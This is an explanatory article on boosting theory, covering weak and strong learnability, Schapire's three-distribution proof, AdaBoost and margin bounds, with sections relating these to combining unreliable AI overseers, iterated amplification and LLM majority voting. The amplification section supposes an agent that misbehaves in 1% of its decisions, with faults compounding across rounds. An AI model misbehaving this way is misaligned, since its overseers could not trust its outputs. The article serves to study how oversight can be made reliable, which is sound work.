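# Boosting weak learners into strong learners, and what it implies for making AI overseers reliable

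## Weak learners, strong learners and unreliable overseers

Boosting is a machine learning technique that turns a training procedure barely better than chance into one that is almost always right. It runs the original procedure many times, each time giving extra weight to the cases that earlier runs got wrong, and combines the resulting rules by a vote. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked in 1988 and 1989 whether any method could do this. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that one can, and practical algorithms followed, the best known being AdaBoost.

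AI safety researchers face a similar problem. An overseer (a person, a model or some combination of them that judges an AI system's outputs) may be fairly reliable but still not reliable enough. Several proposals would combine many such overseers into a better one. Whether boosting theory supports these proposals at all depends on its exact assumptions, so the definitions come first.

### Learning from examples

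This section uses a model of learning that Valiant introduced in 1984. Suppose the task is to tell whether a computer program contains a security flaw. Each program is an instance, the correct answer (flawed or not) is its label, and the two together are an example. Some kinds of program turn up more often than others, and the distribution D describes these frequencies. The learner receives random examples from D and then outputs a hypothesis, a rule that predicts a label for any program, including programs the learner never saw. The error of the hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a fresh random program from D, and its accuracy is one minus the error.

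No learner can guarantee zero error under these conditions. It may receive an unrepresentative sample, and even a representative one will lack some rare cases. The user therefore sets a limit for each problem. δ (delta) is the highest acceptable chance that a run fails, and ε (epsilon) is the highest acceptable error when a run succeeds. This is why the model is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

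*The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990) defines a strong learner as one that, with probability at least 1 − δ, outputs a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. It must do this for every target rule in some class of rules, every distribution D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. Its running time may grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem, which excludes learners that succeed by trying every possible rule.

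Kearns and Valiant point out in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that requiring a learner to succeed on every distribution is milder than it sounds, because the learner is tested on the same distribution it was trained on. If some kind of program almost never appears among the training examples, it hardly counts towards the error.

### Slightly better than guessing

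Weak learning drops ε and keeps the other requirements. A weak learner only has to beat a coin flip by some edge γ (gamma). *Weak Learnability and Boosting* (Hazan and Eisenach, 2016) defines it as a learner that, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns a hypothesis with error at most 1/2 − γ. If γ is 0.01, the hypothesis must be at least 51% accurate. Kearns and Valiant's original definition lets the edge shrink as the problem grows, but no faster than one over a polynomial. They mainly wanted to prove that certain learning problems can't be solved efficiently, and such a result is stronger if it rules out even 51% accuracy. They showed, for example, that an efficient way to learn Boolean formulae slightly better than guessing would break the RSA cryptosystem.

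A weak learner is a procedure that produces one rule, called a weak hypothesis, each time it is run. A code reviewer who judges 51% of programs correctly is like a weak hypothesis. If he is consistent, he gives the same verdicts when shown the same programs again. A weak learner is more like a school for reviewers. Given any set of programs labeled with the right answers, the school trains a reviewer who does a little better than chance on programs of that sort. It must do this even when the set consists mostly of programs that its earlier graduates judged wrongly. This requirement is the every-distribution assumption, and the guarantee of boosting depends on it.

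In *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, a class project from December 1988, Kearns shows why an edge over guessing on a single distribution may not be enough for boosting. His example uses a large number n that is the product of two primes. Some numbers are remainders that perfect squares leave on division by n, and others are not. Cryptographers assume that, for suitably chosen candidates, nobody who lacks the two primes can efficiently tell which are which with any real advantage over guessing. Kearns adds two giveaway instances to this problem, one always positive and one always negative, and fixes the distribution so that they make up 1% of what the learner sees. A learner can now get the giveaways right and flip a coin on the rest, for an accuracy of 50.5%. But it can't do noticeably better without breaking the cryptographic assumption, because its whole edge comes from the giveaways and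 would disappear on a distribution that left them out. Kearns concluded that any proof that weak learning implies strong learning must use the edge on every distribution, not just the one the user cares about.

### The hypothesis boosting question

Kearns and Valiant left open whether a class of rules that has an efficient weak learner must also have an efficient strong one. This question became known as the hypothesis boosting problem.

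The evidence was mixed on whether weak and strong learnability are equivalent. According to the lecture slides *Boosting*, researchers knew how to strongly learn every class they knew how to weakly learn, and the classes known to be hard to learn strongly were also hard to learn weakly. But Kearns and Valiant had shown that the two notions are not equivalent under a uniform distribution over the instances, because an efficient procedure can then learn monotone Boolean functions (functions whose output never switches from 1 to 0 when an input switches from 0 to 1) weakly but not strongly. Schapire writes that it therefore "did not seem implausible" that the two notions would differ in general.

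Kearns also noticed that the question is almost entirely about computation rather than data. A learner with unlimited time needs essentially as many examples for weak learning as for strong learning. The examples therefore already contain enough information for a very accurate rule, but it was unclear whether an efficient procedure could find that rule using only another procedure that detects faint correlations.

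Schapire proved that any class that can be learned weakly can also be learned strongly. To show that a class is learnable, a researcher therefore need only find a method that is right 51% of the time on every distribution. The theorem also implies that if no efficient method can learn a class to 99.9% accuracy, then there is some distribution on which no efficient method does even slightly better than guessing.

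### Voting, and when it helps

The natural first attempt at boosting is much simpler than anything Schapire did: run the weak learner several times and let the hypotheses vote. Suppose three voters each err with probability a, independently of one another. The majority errs when exactly two of them err or when all three do, which has probability

3a²(1 − a) + a³ = 3a² − 2a³.

Voters who err 10% of the time give a majority that errs 2.8% of the time. At 1% each, the majority errs about three times in ten thousand. With voters close to chance the gain is small (three voters who err 40% of the time produce a majority that errs 35.2% of the time), but more voters make up for it. Let m voters each be right with probability 1/2 + γ. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a count of independent successes is likely to stray from its average, gives in the form that Kearns and Valiant state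 it

probability that the majority errs ≤ exp(−γ²m / (1 + 2γ)).

The error falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. According to the formula, guaranteeing 99% accuracy takes about 550 voters who are each 60% accurate, or about 47,000 who are each 51% accurate. Cutting the error by another factor of ten, to 0.1%, takes only 50% more voters.

All of this depends on independence, and rerunning a weak learner does not provide the kind the formula requires. Kearns shows this with a small example. The instances are strings of five bits, and the rule to learn is "the first bit is 1". The weak learner starts with the strictest rule, that all five bits must be 1. Whenever a positive example contains a 0, the learner drops that bit from its rule, and it stops as soon as the rule accepts noticeably more than half of the positive examples. It never errs on negative examples. The positive examples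 are 10111 with probability 51%, 11011 and 11101 with 24% each, and 11110 with 1%.

A run stops as soon as it encounters 10111, because it then drops the second bit and accepts 51% of the positives. Hardly any run encounters the rare 11110 first, so nearly all the resulting rules require the fifth bit to be 1, and the majority rejects 11110 no matter how many runs vote. Kearns concluded only that the error on positives cannot fall below 1%, but his numbers imply a much higher error. About two runs in three stop before encountering 11011, and the same is true of 11101, so a majority vote over many runs rejects both of those too. Its accuracy on positives is 51%, the same as that of a typical single run.

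The runs in this example are independent in the statistician's sense, because each one draws its own random examples, but they don't have a better-than-even chance of being right on every instance. A vote among many runs is almost certainly right on an instance that most runs get right, and almost certainly wrong on one that most get wrong. Average accuracy is not enough to predict which will happen. A reviewer with 90% accuracy might have a 10% chance of erring on each program, at random, in which case a vote of three independent opinions cuts the error to 2.8%. Or he might err every time on the same tenth of programs, in which case even a thousand opinions leave the error at 10%.

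Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using language models to solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes over a million moves. A system that errs on 1% of steps will fail, on average, after about a hundred. They gave each move to a separate call and drew repeated answers until one answer led every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer is chosen with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With p at 90% and a required lead of eight votes, the wrong move is chosen about once in 43 million times, which makes a million correct steps in a row likely. The system finished without an error. The method requires that the right answer be likely at each step and that no wrong answer be likelier.

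*LEAD* (2026) reports a puzzle, Checkers Jumping, that breaks this condition. Errors cluster on a few hard steps where the model tends to repeat the same wrong move, so extra votes only confirm the mistake. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues, more hopefully, that models' errors on the parts of an answer that matter vary from sample to sample, and that this is why voting recovers so much accuracy. That fits the Towers of Hanoi result, where errors were rare on every step, but Checkers Jumping shows that it does not hold for every task. Accuracy averaged over a whole task would not reveal whether the task has such hard steps.

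### Overseers made of many calls

Among AI proposals, iterated amplification raises the question most directly. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks too complicated for a person to judge unaided. A human expert splits a hard question into easier subquestions, passes these to several copies of the current AI agent, and assembles an answer from the replies. The agent then trains to predict the answers of this whole team, and copies of the improved agent are used in the next round. Cotra's outline, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, calls the first half of each round amplification and the second half distillation. Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five toy problems, such as finding distances in a graph, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The agent trained only on answers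 the program produced by splitting up questions and combining the replies, but it learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. The experiments do not show whether people can split up real questions in this way.

More calls also mean more chances to fail. The textbook chapter *Iterated Amplification* gives an example in which an agent misbehaves in 1% of its decisions, and a result that draws on ten decisions is bad whenever any one of them is bad. The result is then bad 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If the next agent faithfully imitates that team, faults included, and ten of its decisions go into the following round, the figure rises to 63%. The scheme becomes more capable but less reliable with each round, so it needs a further step to restore reliability. Christiano calls this step reliability amplification. It combines several agents that usually behave well into a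 system that misbehaves less often than any one of them. Christiano's 2018 essay series, also titled *Iterated Amplification*, includes it among the possible approaches to the scheme's unsolved parts. Boosting looks like a precedent because it provably combines many calls to a component that is barely better than chance into a system as accurate as desired.

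## Schapire's proof that weak learning implies strong learning

Before 1990 there were two good reasons to expect that boosting was impossible. First, the obvious method, rerunning a weak learner and taking a vote, failed in Kearns's five-bit example because the vote repeated the mistakes that most runs had in common. Second, monotone Boolean functions, a natural class of problems, could be learned weakly but not strongly under the uniform distribution.

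Kearns's example counts against only one method, and he had already found a better one for a special case. Suppose a weak learner's hypotheses never reject a sound program but catch only a small share of the flawed ones. Kearns runs the learner repeatedly, and the only flawed programs he gives it each time are those that every earlier hypothesis passed, so each run catches more of them. The combined rule passes a program only if every hypothesis passes it, so it never rejects a sound program, however many hypotheses are added. A hypothesis that is right 51% of the time on both sound and flawed programs is harder to use, because it introduces nearly as many mistakes as it corrects. Kearns ended his note with three guesses at how to filter the examples in that case, none of which he had proved or refuted.

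The monotone functions were a more serious obstacle, because the difficulty lay in the problem itself rather than in a particular method. In *On Learning Monotone Boolean Functions*, Blum, Burch and Langford later worked out almost exactly how much accuracy is possible under the uniform distribution, where every string of n bits is equally likely. Their weak learner considers only three rules: always output 1, always output 0, or output 1 when most of the bits are 1. This works because a monotone function equals 1 at least as often among strings with many 1s as among strings with few. One of the three rules always has an error of at most 1/2 − 0.04/√n, so for strings of 10,000 bits the guaranteed accuracy is 50.04%. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee an edge of more than the order of (log n)/√n from a polynomial number of examples, even if it can choose the strings and has unlimited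 computing time. That limit falls towards zero as n grows, so no booster could bring these rules anywhere near 99% accuracy.

This doesn't rule out boosting a true weak learner. The three rules are guaranteed to beat random guessing only when all strings are equally likely, but Schapire's proof runs the learner on three different distributions and needs it to beat random guessing on each.

### Three distributions

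The weak learner first trains on D, the distribution the user cares about, and returns a hypothesis h1.

For the next run, the algorithm builds a new distribution, D2, by filtering D. It flips a fair coin before each example. On heads, it draws programs from D until h1 judges one correctly, and on tails, until h1 judges one incorrectly. It passes that program, with its correct label, to the weak learner. h1 is therefore right exactly half the time on D2. The weak learner trains on D2 and returns h2.

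The last distribution, D3, is D restricted to the programs on which h1 and h2 disagree. The algorithm draws programs from D, discards those on which the two hypotheses agree, and trains the weak learner on the rest to get h3. It needs labels only to train h3, not to select the programs.

The output is the majority vote of h1, h2 and h3. If h1 and h2 agree, the output is their label, and if they disagree, it is h3's label. Since h3's label affects the output only for programs on which h1 and h2 disagree, h3 trains only on those programs.

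Both h1 and its reverse are right exactly half the time on D2, so a hypothesis with an edge there must contain information that h1 does not. Training h2 only on the programs that h1 got wrong, as one of Kearns's untested proposals does, would not guarantee this. A weak learner could then return h1 with all its answers reversed, which satisfies the definition of weak learning because it is right on all of h1's mistakes, but contains no new information.

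D2 is also where the construction fails for monotone functions. Suppose the target function equals 1 on exactly half of all strings, n is odd, and h1 is the majority rule of Blum and colleagues. D2 is designed so that the majority rule is right half the time. Always answering 1 or always answering 0 is also right exactly half the time, because h1's correct answers and its mistakes are each split evenly between strings labeled 1 and strings labeled 0. None of their learner's rules beats guessing on D2, so the construction stops at its second step.

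### Why the vote errs less often

Let α = 1/2 − γ be the weak learner's error, and assume for now that each hypothesis has an error of exactly α on its training distribution.

The mistakes that h2 makes on D2 fall into two groups. Let p be the probability, on D2, that h2 is wrong and h1 is wrong too. Let q be the probability, again on D2, that h2 is wrong and h1 is right. Together they make up all of h2's error on D2:

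p + q = α.

The user cares about D rather than D2, so these probabilities need converting back. Programs that h1 gets wrong have a total probability of α on D and 1/2 on D2. The filter raises or lowers the weight of all these programs by the same factor, so to return to D one multiplies by α/(1/2), which is 2α. Programs that h1 gets right have a total probability of 1 − α on D and 1/2 on D2, so for them the factor is 2(1 − α). On D, then:

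- h1 and h2 are both wrong with probability 2αp
- h1 is right and h2 is wrong with probability 2(1 − α)q
- h1 is wrong and h2 is right with probability α − 2αp

The last line holds because h1 is wrong with probability α in all, and h2 shares the mistake in 2αp of that. Adding the last two lines gives the probability that h1 and h2 disagree:

2(1 − α)q + α − 2αp.

The vote is wrong if h1 and h2 are both wrong, or if they disagree and h3 sides with the one that is wrong. On disagreements h3 errs with probability α. The error of the vote is therefore

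2αp + α[2(1 − α)q + α − 2αp]
= 2α(1 − α)p + 2α(1 − α)q + α²
= 2α(1 − α)(p + q) + α²
= 2α²(1 − α) + α²
= 3α² − 2α³.

Schapire calls this function g(α). It equals the error of a majority vote of three independent voters, but the proof doesn't assume that the hypotheses err independently. Only the sum of p and q matters, so h2 can repeat h1's mistakes or make new ones without changing the result.

An example with 1,000 equally common programs and α = 0.4 shows how this is possible. h1 misjudges 400 programs. Suppose h2 is wrong only where h1 is also wrong, so that p = 0.4 and q = 0. Then both are wrong on 320 programs and they disagree on 80. h3 gets 32 of those 80 wrong, so the vote is wrong on 352 programs in all. Suppose instead that h2 is wrong only where h1 is right, so that p = 0 and q = 0.4. Then they are never both wrong, but they disagree on 880 programs. h3 gets 40% of those wrong,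 so the vote is again wrong on 352.

The hypotheses might also do better than the weak learner guarantees, and the proof has to show that this can't backfire. It is obvious for h3, since a more accurate tie-breaker only helps. Suppose h1 has an error of α₁, which is at most α. The same calculation then multiplies p by 2α₁(1 − α) and q by 2α(1 − α₁). The second factor is at least as large, so the worst case puts all of h2's mistakes into q, and the error of the vote is at most

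2α² + α₁α(1 − 2α).

Since α is below 1/2, this grows with α₁ and reaches g(α) exactly when α₁ = α. A smaller error for h2 lowers p + q, which also lowers the total.

### Repeating the construction

One round raises a learner's accuracy only from 60% to 64.8%. But the three-run procedure is also a learner that works on every distribution, because the weak learner inside it does. Schapire therefore repeats the construction with this procedure in place of the weak learner. Each of the three hypotheses is then a vote of three, and each new round triples the number of weak hypotheses.

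| Rounds | Error at most | Weak hypotheses, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.352 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 27 |
| 4 | 0.101 | 81 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 243 |
| 6 | 0.0024 | 729 |

The error falls slowly at first and then very quickly. When α is between 1/4 and 1/2, each round multiplies the edge by a factor between 11/8 and 3/2. Once α is below 1/4, the bound g(α) < 3α² matters more, and each round roughly squares the error. A seventh round would reduce the error from 0.0024 to about 0.00002.

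A learner that starts at 51% accuracy needs twelve rounds and up to 531,441 weak hypotheses to get its error below 0.1%. The first six rounds raise its accuracy only to about 61%. The number of rounds grows with log(1/γ) and log log(1/ε), so the number of hypotheses is polynomial in 1/γ and log(1/ε), which makes the method efficient in Schapire's sense.

The result is a nested majority vote rather than a single vote over all the hypotheses. With six rounds, as few as 64 of the 729 hypotheses can decide the outcome, if they form a majority at every level. Each round includes five steps that could fail by chance: three runs of a learner and two estimates of error, which are explained below. The algorithm allows each step a fifth of the permitted failure probability δ, so the chance that at least one fails is at most δ.

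The output is usually more complicated than the rules it combines, and in general no booster could avoid this. Consider rules that consist of two lists of conditions, each of any length, and answer 1 when every condition on at least one list holds. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient procedure can always find an accurate rule of this form from examples, even when one exists. But it is easy to find a rule of this form that is slightly more accurate than chance. A booster that always returned the same kind of rule as its weak learner would therefore solve a problem believed to be infeasible. Schapire's algorithm avoids this contradiction because its output may take any form that a computer can evaluate efficiently.

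### Why the weak learner must beat one half

If α is exactly 1/2, then g(α) is also 1/2, so repeating the construction brings no improvement. Random guessing is also right half the time with two labels, but only a third of the time with three, so a three-label learner with 40% accuracy on every distribution might seem good enough to boost.

Schapire shows that with more than two labels, beating random guessing is not enough for boosting. Suppose a learner must label programs as sound, accidentally flawed or deliberately flawed, and that sound programs are easy to recognize but nobody can tell the two kinds of flaw apart. The learner can identify the sound programs and flip a coin on the rest. It is right at least half the time on every distribution, well above the one third expected from random guessing, but no method can boost it further because it has no information about which flaws are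 deliberate. Schapire therefore requires a weak learner to be right slightly more than half the time on every distribution, however many labels there are. The learner in this example doesn't meet that requirement, because it is right only half the time when all the programs are flawed.

### Waiting for rare mistakes

Filtering requires more draws as the hypotheses improve. In the last round of the table, h1 is wrong on only 2.8% of programs, so the algorithm must draw about 35 programs on average to find one mistake. If h1 were wrong on one program in a million, the algorithm would have to draw a million on average.

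Each round also draws its examples through the filters of the rounds outside it. If every hypothesis errs exactly as often as the guarantee allows, a weak learner behind the D2 filter in all six rounds uses up about 3,500 programs for every one it trains on.

Schapire's algorithm avoids waiting endlessly for examples by first checking whether it needs them. After obtaining h1, it estimates h1's error on a fresh sample from D. If the error is clearly below the target ε, the algorithm returns h1 and stops. Otherwise h1 is wrong at least ε/3 of the time, so finding one of its mistakes takes at most 3/ε draws on average. The algorithm then checks h2 on D in a similar way. Schapire proves that if h2 isn't good enough either, h1 and h2 disagree on at least ε/4 of D. The average wait for an example is therefore at most 4/ε draws.

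These waits multiply with nesting, but the inner rounds have much easier error targets. In the six-round example, the outermost target is 0.24%, the next is 2.8% and the one after that is 10%. Most of the waiting therefore happens in the outer rounds, and the total number of examples stays polynomial, growing roughly as 1/ε².

Schapire then reduces this to roughly 1/ε by making h1 worse on purpose. During training, the algorithm uses a modified copy of h1 that sometimes gives the wrong answer deliberately, which is possible because training examples come with their correct labels. The algorithm sets the rate of deliberate mistakes so that the copy errs between α/2 and α of the time. Because the copy errs at least α/2 of the time, the bound on the average wait falls from 4/ε to 4/α. In the last round of the example, it falls from about 1,700 draws to about 140. The final vote uses the original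 h1, so the deliberate mistakes do not make the output less accurate.

The proof assumes that the labels are correct. If some are wrong, a search for h1's mistakes will also turn up programs that h1 judged correctly, and their share will grow as h1 improves. Schapire left open whether the construction could be modified to handle noisy data.

### Short rules and hard problems

The proof unexpectedly implies that a learner can always summarize its examples in a short rule. Suppose we want to fit a million labeled programs perfectly. We can take any strong learner, fix its error at 1/4, and boost it, treating all the programs as equally likely and setting the target error below one in a million. A rule that misjudged even one program would miss that target, so the output must be right on every program. Five rounds are enough, with at most 243 hypotheses. Six rounds, with at most 729 hypotheses,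 would be enough for a hundred billion programs.

In general, the size of the rule grows only polynomially with the logarithm of the number of examples. Schapire shows that the size need not depend on the number of examples when instances and rules are finite strings of limited length, as they are for programs. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved in 1987 that a procedure that can always compress labeled examples into a short rule can also learn. Schapire proves a partial converse, that an efficient procedure for learning can also be used to compress labeled examples into a short rule.

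The theorem also implies that if no efficient procedure can learn a class well, then every efficient procedure must fail to get even a slight edge over random guessing on some distribution, for some rule in the class. The booster can help to find such a distribution. If its final rule is less accurate than the theorem guarantees, and an unlucky sample is not the cause, then the weak learner must have fallen short on at least one of the distributions that the booster gave it.

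Schapire proves a stronger version for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Take a function that no small circuit can compute exactly, where "small" means that the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Suppose that on every distribution of inputs, some small circuit did slightly better than guessing. Then a procedure that searched through all small circuits for one with this edge would be a weak learner, although a very slow one. Boosting would turn it into a strong learner, and the compression result would turn the strong learner's output into a small circuit that is right on every input, which contradicts the choice of function. So for infinitely many input lengths there must be a distribution on which every small circuit does hardly better than a coin flip, even if some small circuit is right on 99% of inputs when all inputs are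 equally likely. Later work on hard-core sets concentrates this difficulty on a fixed set of inputs.

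## How AdaBoost reweights examples and combines votes

Schapire's construction settled the theoretical question, but it wastes many examples and requires the weak learner's edge over random guessing to be specified in advance. Yoav Freund soon found a considerably more efficient algorithm, boost-by-majority, but it had the same requirement. Freund and Schapire (1995) removed that requirement in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, with an algorithm they called AdaBoost, for "adaptive boosting".

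AdaBoost works on a fixed training set of n examples. Example i is a program xᵢ with a label yᵢ, which is +1 if the program is flawed and −1 if it is sound. A hypothesis h also outputs +1 or −1, so yᵢh(xᵢ) is +1 when h is right about program i and −1 when it is wrong. Dₜ(i) is the weight of example i in round t, and the weights in each round add up to one.

1. Start with equal weights, D₁(i) = 1/n.
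2. In round t, train the weak learner on the weighted examples to get a hypothesis hₜ.
3. Add up the weights of the examples that hₜ gets wrong. The sum is the weighted error εₜ.
4. Give hₜ a vote of size αₜ = ½ ln((1 − εₜ)/εₜ).
5. Compute the new weights Dₜ₊₁(i) = Dₜ(i) exp(−αₜyᵢhₜ(xᵢ)) / Zₜ, where Zₜ is whatever number makes them add up to one. Examples that hₜ got wrong gain weight, and examples it got right lose weight.
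6. After T rounds, add up the votes αₜhₜ(x) for a program x and output the sign of the total.

This notation follows *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002). The 1995 version lowers the weights of correctly classified examples and leaves the others unchanged, which gives the same weights after rescaling. If a weak learner cannot handle weights, the booster can draw a training set at random, picking each example with a probability equal to its weight.

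Reweighting replaces the filtering in Schapire's proof. If AdaBoost still misclassifies only one training example, it can raise that example's weight at once instead of drawing thousands of programs to find another like it. But AdaBoost corrects mistakes only on the programs in its training set, so the final vote may still be wrong about new ones.

### Three rounds by hand

In this example, ten programs have lengths of 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000 lines. The programs with 400, 500, 600 and 1,000 lines are flawed, and the rest are sound. The weak learner returns the best decision stump, a rule that compares a single feature with a single threshold. Length is the only feature here, and every stump gets at least three programs wrong.

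In the first round each program has a weight of 0.1. The weak learner returns the stump "flawed if longer than 300 lines", which misclassifies the programs of 700, 800 and 900 lines. Its weighted error is 0.3, so its vote is ½ ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.424. AdaBoost multiplies the weights of the three misclassified programs by e^0.424, or 1.53, and the weights of the other seven by e^−0.424, or 0.65. It then divides each weight by the new total, 0.917, which gives 0.167 for each misclassified program and 0.071 for each of the others.

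In the second round, the best stump is "flawed if longer than 900 lines". It misses the flawed programs of 400, 500 and 600 lines, which have a combined weight of 0.214, so its vote is 0.650. In the third round, those three programs have half of the total weight, and the best stump is "flawed if 600 lines or shorter". It is wrong about four programs, but they all have low weights, so its weighted error is 0.182 and its vote is 0.752.

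| Length in lines | Label | Weight of each, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 300 | sound | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.045 | sound by 0.32 |
| 400 to 600 | flawed | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.167 | flawed by 0.53 |
| 700 to 900 | sound | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.106 | sound by 0.98 |
| 1,000 | flawed | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.045 | flawed by 0.32 |

The combined vote is right about all ten programs. Each program receives two right votes and one wrong one, so an unweighted majority would also work in this small example.

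After the reweighting, hₜ is right on exactly half of the weight, as in Schapire's proof, so the weak learner has to return a different hypothesis. This applies only to the latest hypothesis. By the third round, the stump from the first round is right on 68% of the weight again, and AdaBoost may well reuse it later.

### Why the training error falls

The proof follows the weights through all the rounds. Let f(x) be the total vote α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x). An example starts with a weight of 1/n, and each round multiplies it by exp(−αₜyᵢhₜ(xᵢ)) and divides it by Zₜ. After T rounds its weight is

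exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ)) / (n · Z₁Z₂…Z_T).

The final weights add up to one, so the average of exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ)) over the training set equals the product Z₁Z₂…Z_T. When the vote is wrong about an example, yᵢf(xᵢ) is zero or negative and the exponential is at least 1. When the vote is right, the exponential is still positive. The average is therefore at least as large as the share of examples that the vote gets wrong:

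training error ≤ Z₁Z₂…Z_T.

In round t, examples with total weight εₜ are multiplied by e^αₜ and the rest by e^−αₜ, so

Zₜ = εₜe^αₜ + (1 − εₜ)e^−αₜ.

The value of αₜ that makes this smallest is ½ ln((1 − εₜ)/εₜ), which is where the formula for the vote comes from. With that value, Zₜ = 2√(εₜ(1 − εₜ)). Writing εₜ as 1/2 − γₜ turns this into √(1 − 4γₜ²), which is at most exp(−2γₜ²). If every hypothesis has an edge of at least γ, then

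training error ≤ exp(−2γ²T).

In the example with ten programs, the product after three rounds is 0.58. This guarantees only that the vote is wrong about at most five programs, so the bound can be far above the actual error in early rounds. It becomes more useful with more rounds. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and γ is 0.1. The training error is a multiple of 1/1,000, so it must be zero once the bound falls below 1/1,000. That happens after ln(1,000)/0.02 = 345.4 rounds, so 346 rounds are enough. For a million examples, 691 are enough. To get the error below 0.1% with weak hypotheses that are 51% accurate, Schapire's nested construction might need 531,441 of them, while AdaBoost needs at most 34,539 to reach that error on its training set.

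Like Schapire's proof, this one does not assume that the hypotheses err independently. Freund and Schapire point out that when every edge equals γ, the bound has the same form as the Chernoff bound for T independent voters who are each right with probability 1/2 + γ. AdaBoost's vote weights also match those of the best possible rule for combining independent voters, which weights each voter by the logarithm of its odds of being right.

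AdaBoost can also be described as minimizing the sum of exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ)) by adding one hypothesis at a time. This penalty rises steeply for examples that the vote gets badly wrong, which is a problem when the labels are wrong.

### What "adaptive" means

A simpler booster can fix the size of its updates in advance and take an unweighted vote at the end. Hazan and Eisenach show that such a booster also reaches zero training error, after about ln(n)/γ² rounds. But the right update size depends on γ, which the user rarely knows. AdaBoost doesn't require γ, because it measures the error of each hypothesis and uses it to set the vote and the update.

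AdaBoost also benefits from hypotheses that do better than the minimum. Its training error is at most exp(−2(γ₁² + … + γ_T²)), where γ_t is the edge of the hypothesis from round t, so a larger edge in any round lowers the bound. Suppose half of the hypotheses have an edge of 0.2 and the other half only 0.05. AdaBoost reaches zero training error on 1,000 examples within 164 rounds. If the guarantee depended only on the least accurate hypothesis, as it did for earlier boosters, it would require 1,382 rounds.

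The same formula gives the effect of a shrinking edge. Freund and Schapire expected weak learners to do worse as the weights move away from the original distribution, and *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) reports that in practice their error does rise from round to round, possibly towards one half. If the rise is slow enough, the sum of the squared edges keeps growing and the bound keeps falling. But if the edge started at 0.2 and halved in every round, the bound would never fall below 89%. The every-distribution assumption rules this out by keeping the edge above a fixed γ on every weighting that AdaBoost produces. A user can see when the assumption fails, because AdaBoost computes εₜ in every round, but this check requires correct labels for the training examples.

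### Why test error can keep falling

A vote with zero training error can still be wrong about new programs. Freund and Schapire's original analysis bounded the error on new examples by the training error plus a term that grows roughly as √(Td/n). Here d is the VC dimension of the weak hypotheses, a standard measure of a class of rules' flexibility, defined as the largest number of instances that the rules can label in every possible way. Stumps on a single feature have a VC dimension of 2, because they can give any two different lengths any pair of labels but cannot label three increasing lengths sound, flawed, sound. The term grows with T, so the analysis predicts that the vote will eventually overfit as rounds are added, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones.

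This sometimes happens, but early experiments often found the opposite. Schapire, Freund and colleagues boosted decision trees on a dataset with 26 classes, one for each letter of the alphabet. A single tree was wrong on 13.8% of the test examples. After five rounds, the combined vote made no errors on the training examples and was wrong on 8.4% of the test examples. After 1,000 rounds, the combined trees had more than two million nodes, but the test error had fallen to 3.1%.

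Their explanation is that the training error measures only whether the vote is right, not by how much. The margin of an example is the weighted share of votes for the right label minus the share for the wrong one (with more than two labels, the most popular wrong one). In the example with ten programs, the shortest programs have a margin of 0.18, because 59% of the vote is right and 41% is wrong. Even when the vote is right about an example, AdaBoost still gives it a large weight if its margin is small, and so continues to work on it. In the letter experiment, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5 after five rounds, and none did after 100 rounds.

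Schapire, Freund and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the following holds for every threshold θ above zero:

error on new examples ≤ share of training examples with margin at most θ + a term of order √(d/(nθ²)), up to logarithmic factors.

The number of rounds does not appear in the bound. The proof approximates a large vote with a small one. Suppose 25 hypotheses are drawn at random in proportion to their votes. If an example has a margin of 0.5, so that 75% of the vote is right, the majority of the 25 will be wrong about it only 0.3% of the time. If the margin is only 0.02, the majority will be wrong roughly 46% of the time. A vote with large margins therefore behaves almost like a small vote, even if it contains a thousand trees, and small votes have much less room to overfit.

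They also proved that AdaBoost produces such margins. If every hypothesis has an edge of at least γ, the share of examples with a margin below any fixed number smaller than γ falls exponentially with the number of rounds. According to *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (Høgsgaard, 2026), every margin exceeds γ/2 after ln(n)/γ² rounds. With n = 1,000 examples and γ = 0.1, this takes 691 rounds, about twice as many as are needed to guarantee zero training error.

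### Breiman's objection

Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented bagging, argued instead that voting methods work mainly by reducing variance, the part of the error that comes from chance differences between training samples. Bagging trains the same learner on many random resamples of the data and combines the results by vote. Breiman's explanation fits bagging well, but it cannot be the whole explanation for boosting. On an artificial dataset called ringnorm, a single stump had an error of 40.6%, compared with 41.4% after bagging and 12.2% after boosting. Boosting reduced the error even though it raised the variance, by Breiman's own definition, from 6.7% to 8.0%. It did so by removing most of the bias, the part of the error that remains however typical the sample is.

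Breiman's evidence against the margin explanation is harder to dismiss. If boosting works because it produces large margins, making the smallest margin as large as possible should work even better. Breiman, and separately Grove and Schuurmans, adjusted the votes of boosted classifiers to do this, and the error on new examples rose more often than it fell. On the ionosphere dataset, Breiman increased the margin of every example, and the test error still went up.

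All of this is consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the error. The limit is also very loose. Schapire, Freund and colleagues said it becomes meaningful only with tens of thousands of training examples, and the ionosphere data contains 351. But a theory that applies only to large datasets does not explain why boosting also works on small ones, and they acknowledged that the theory was incomplete.

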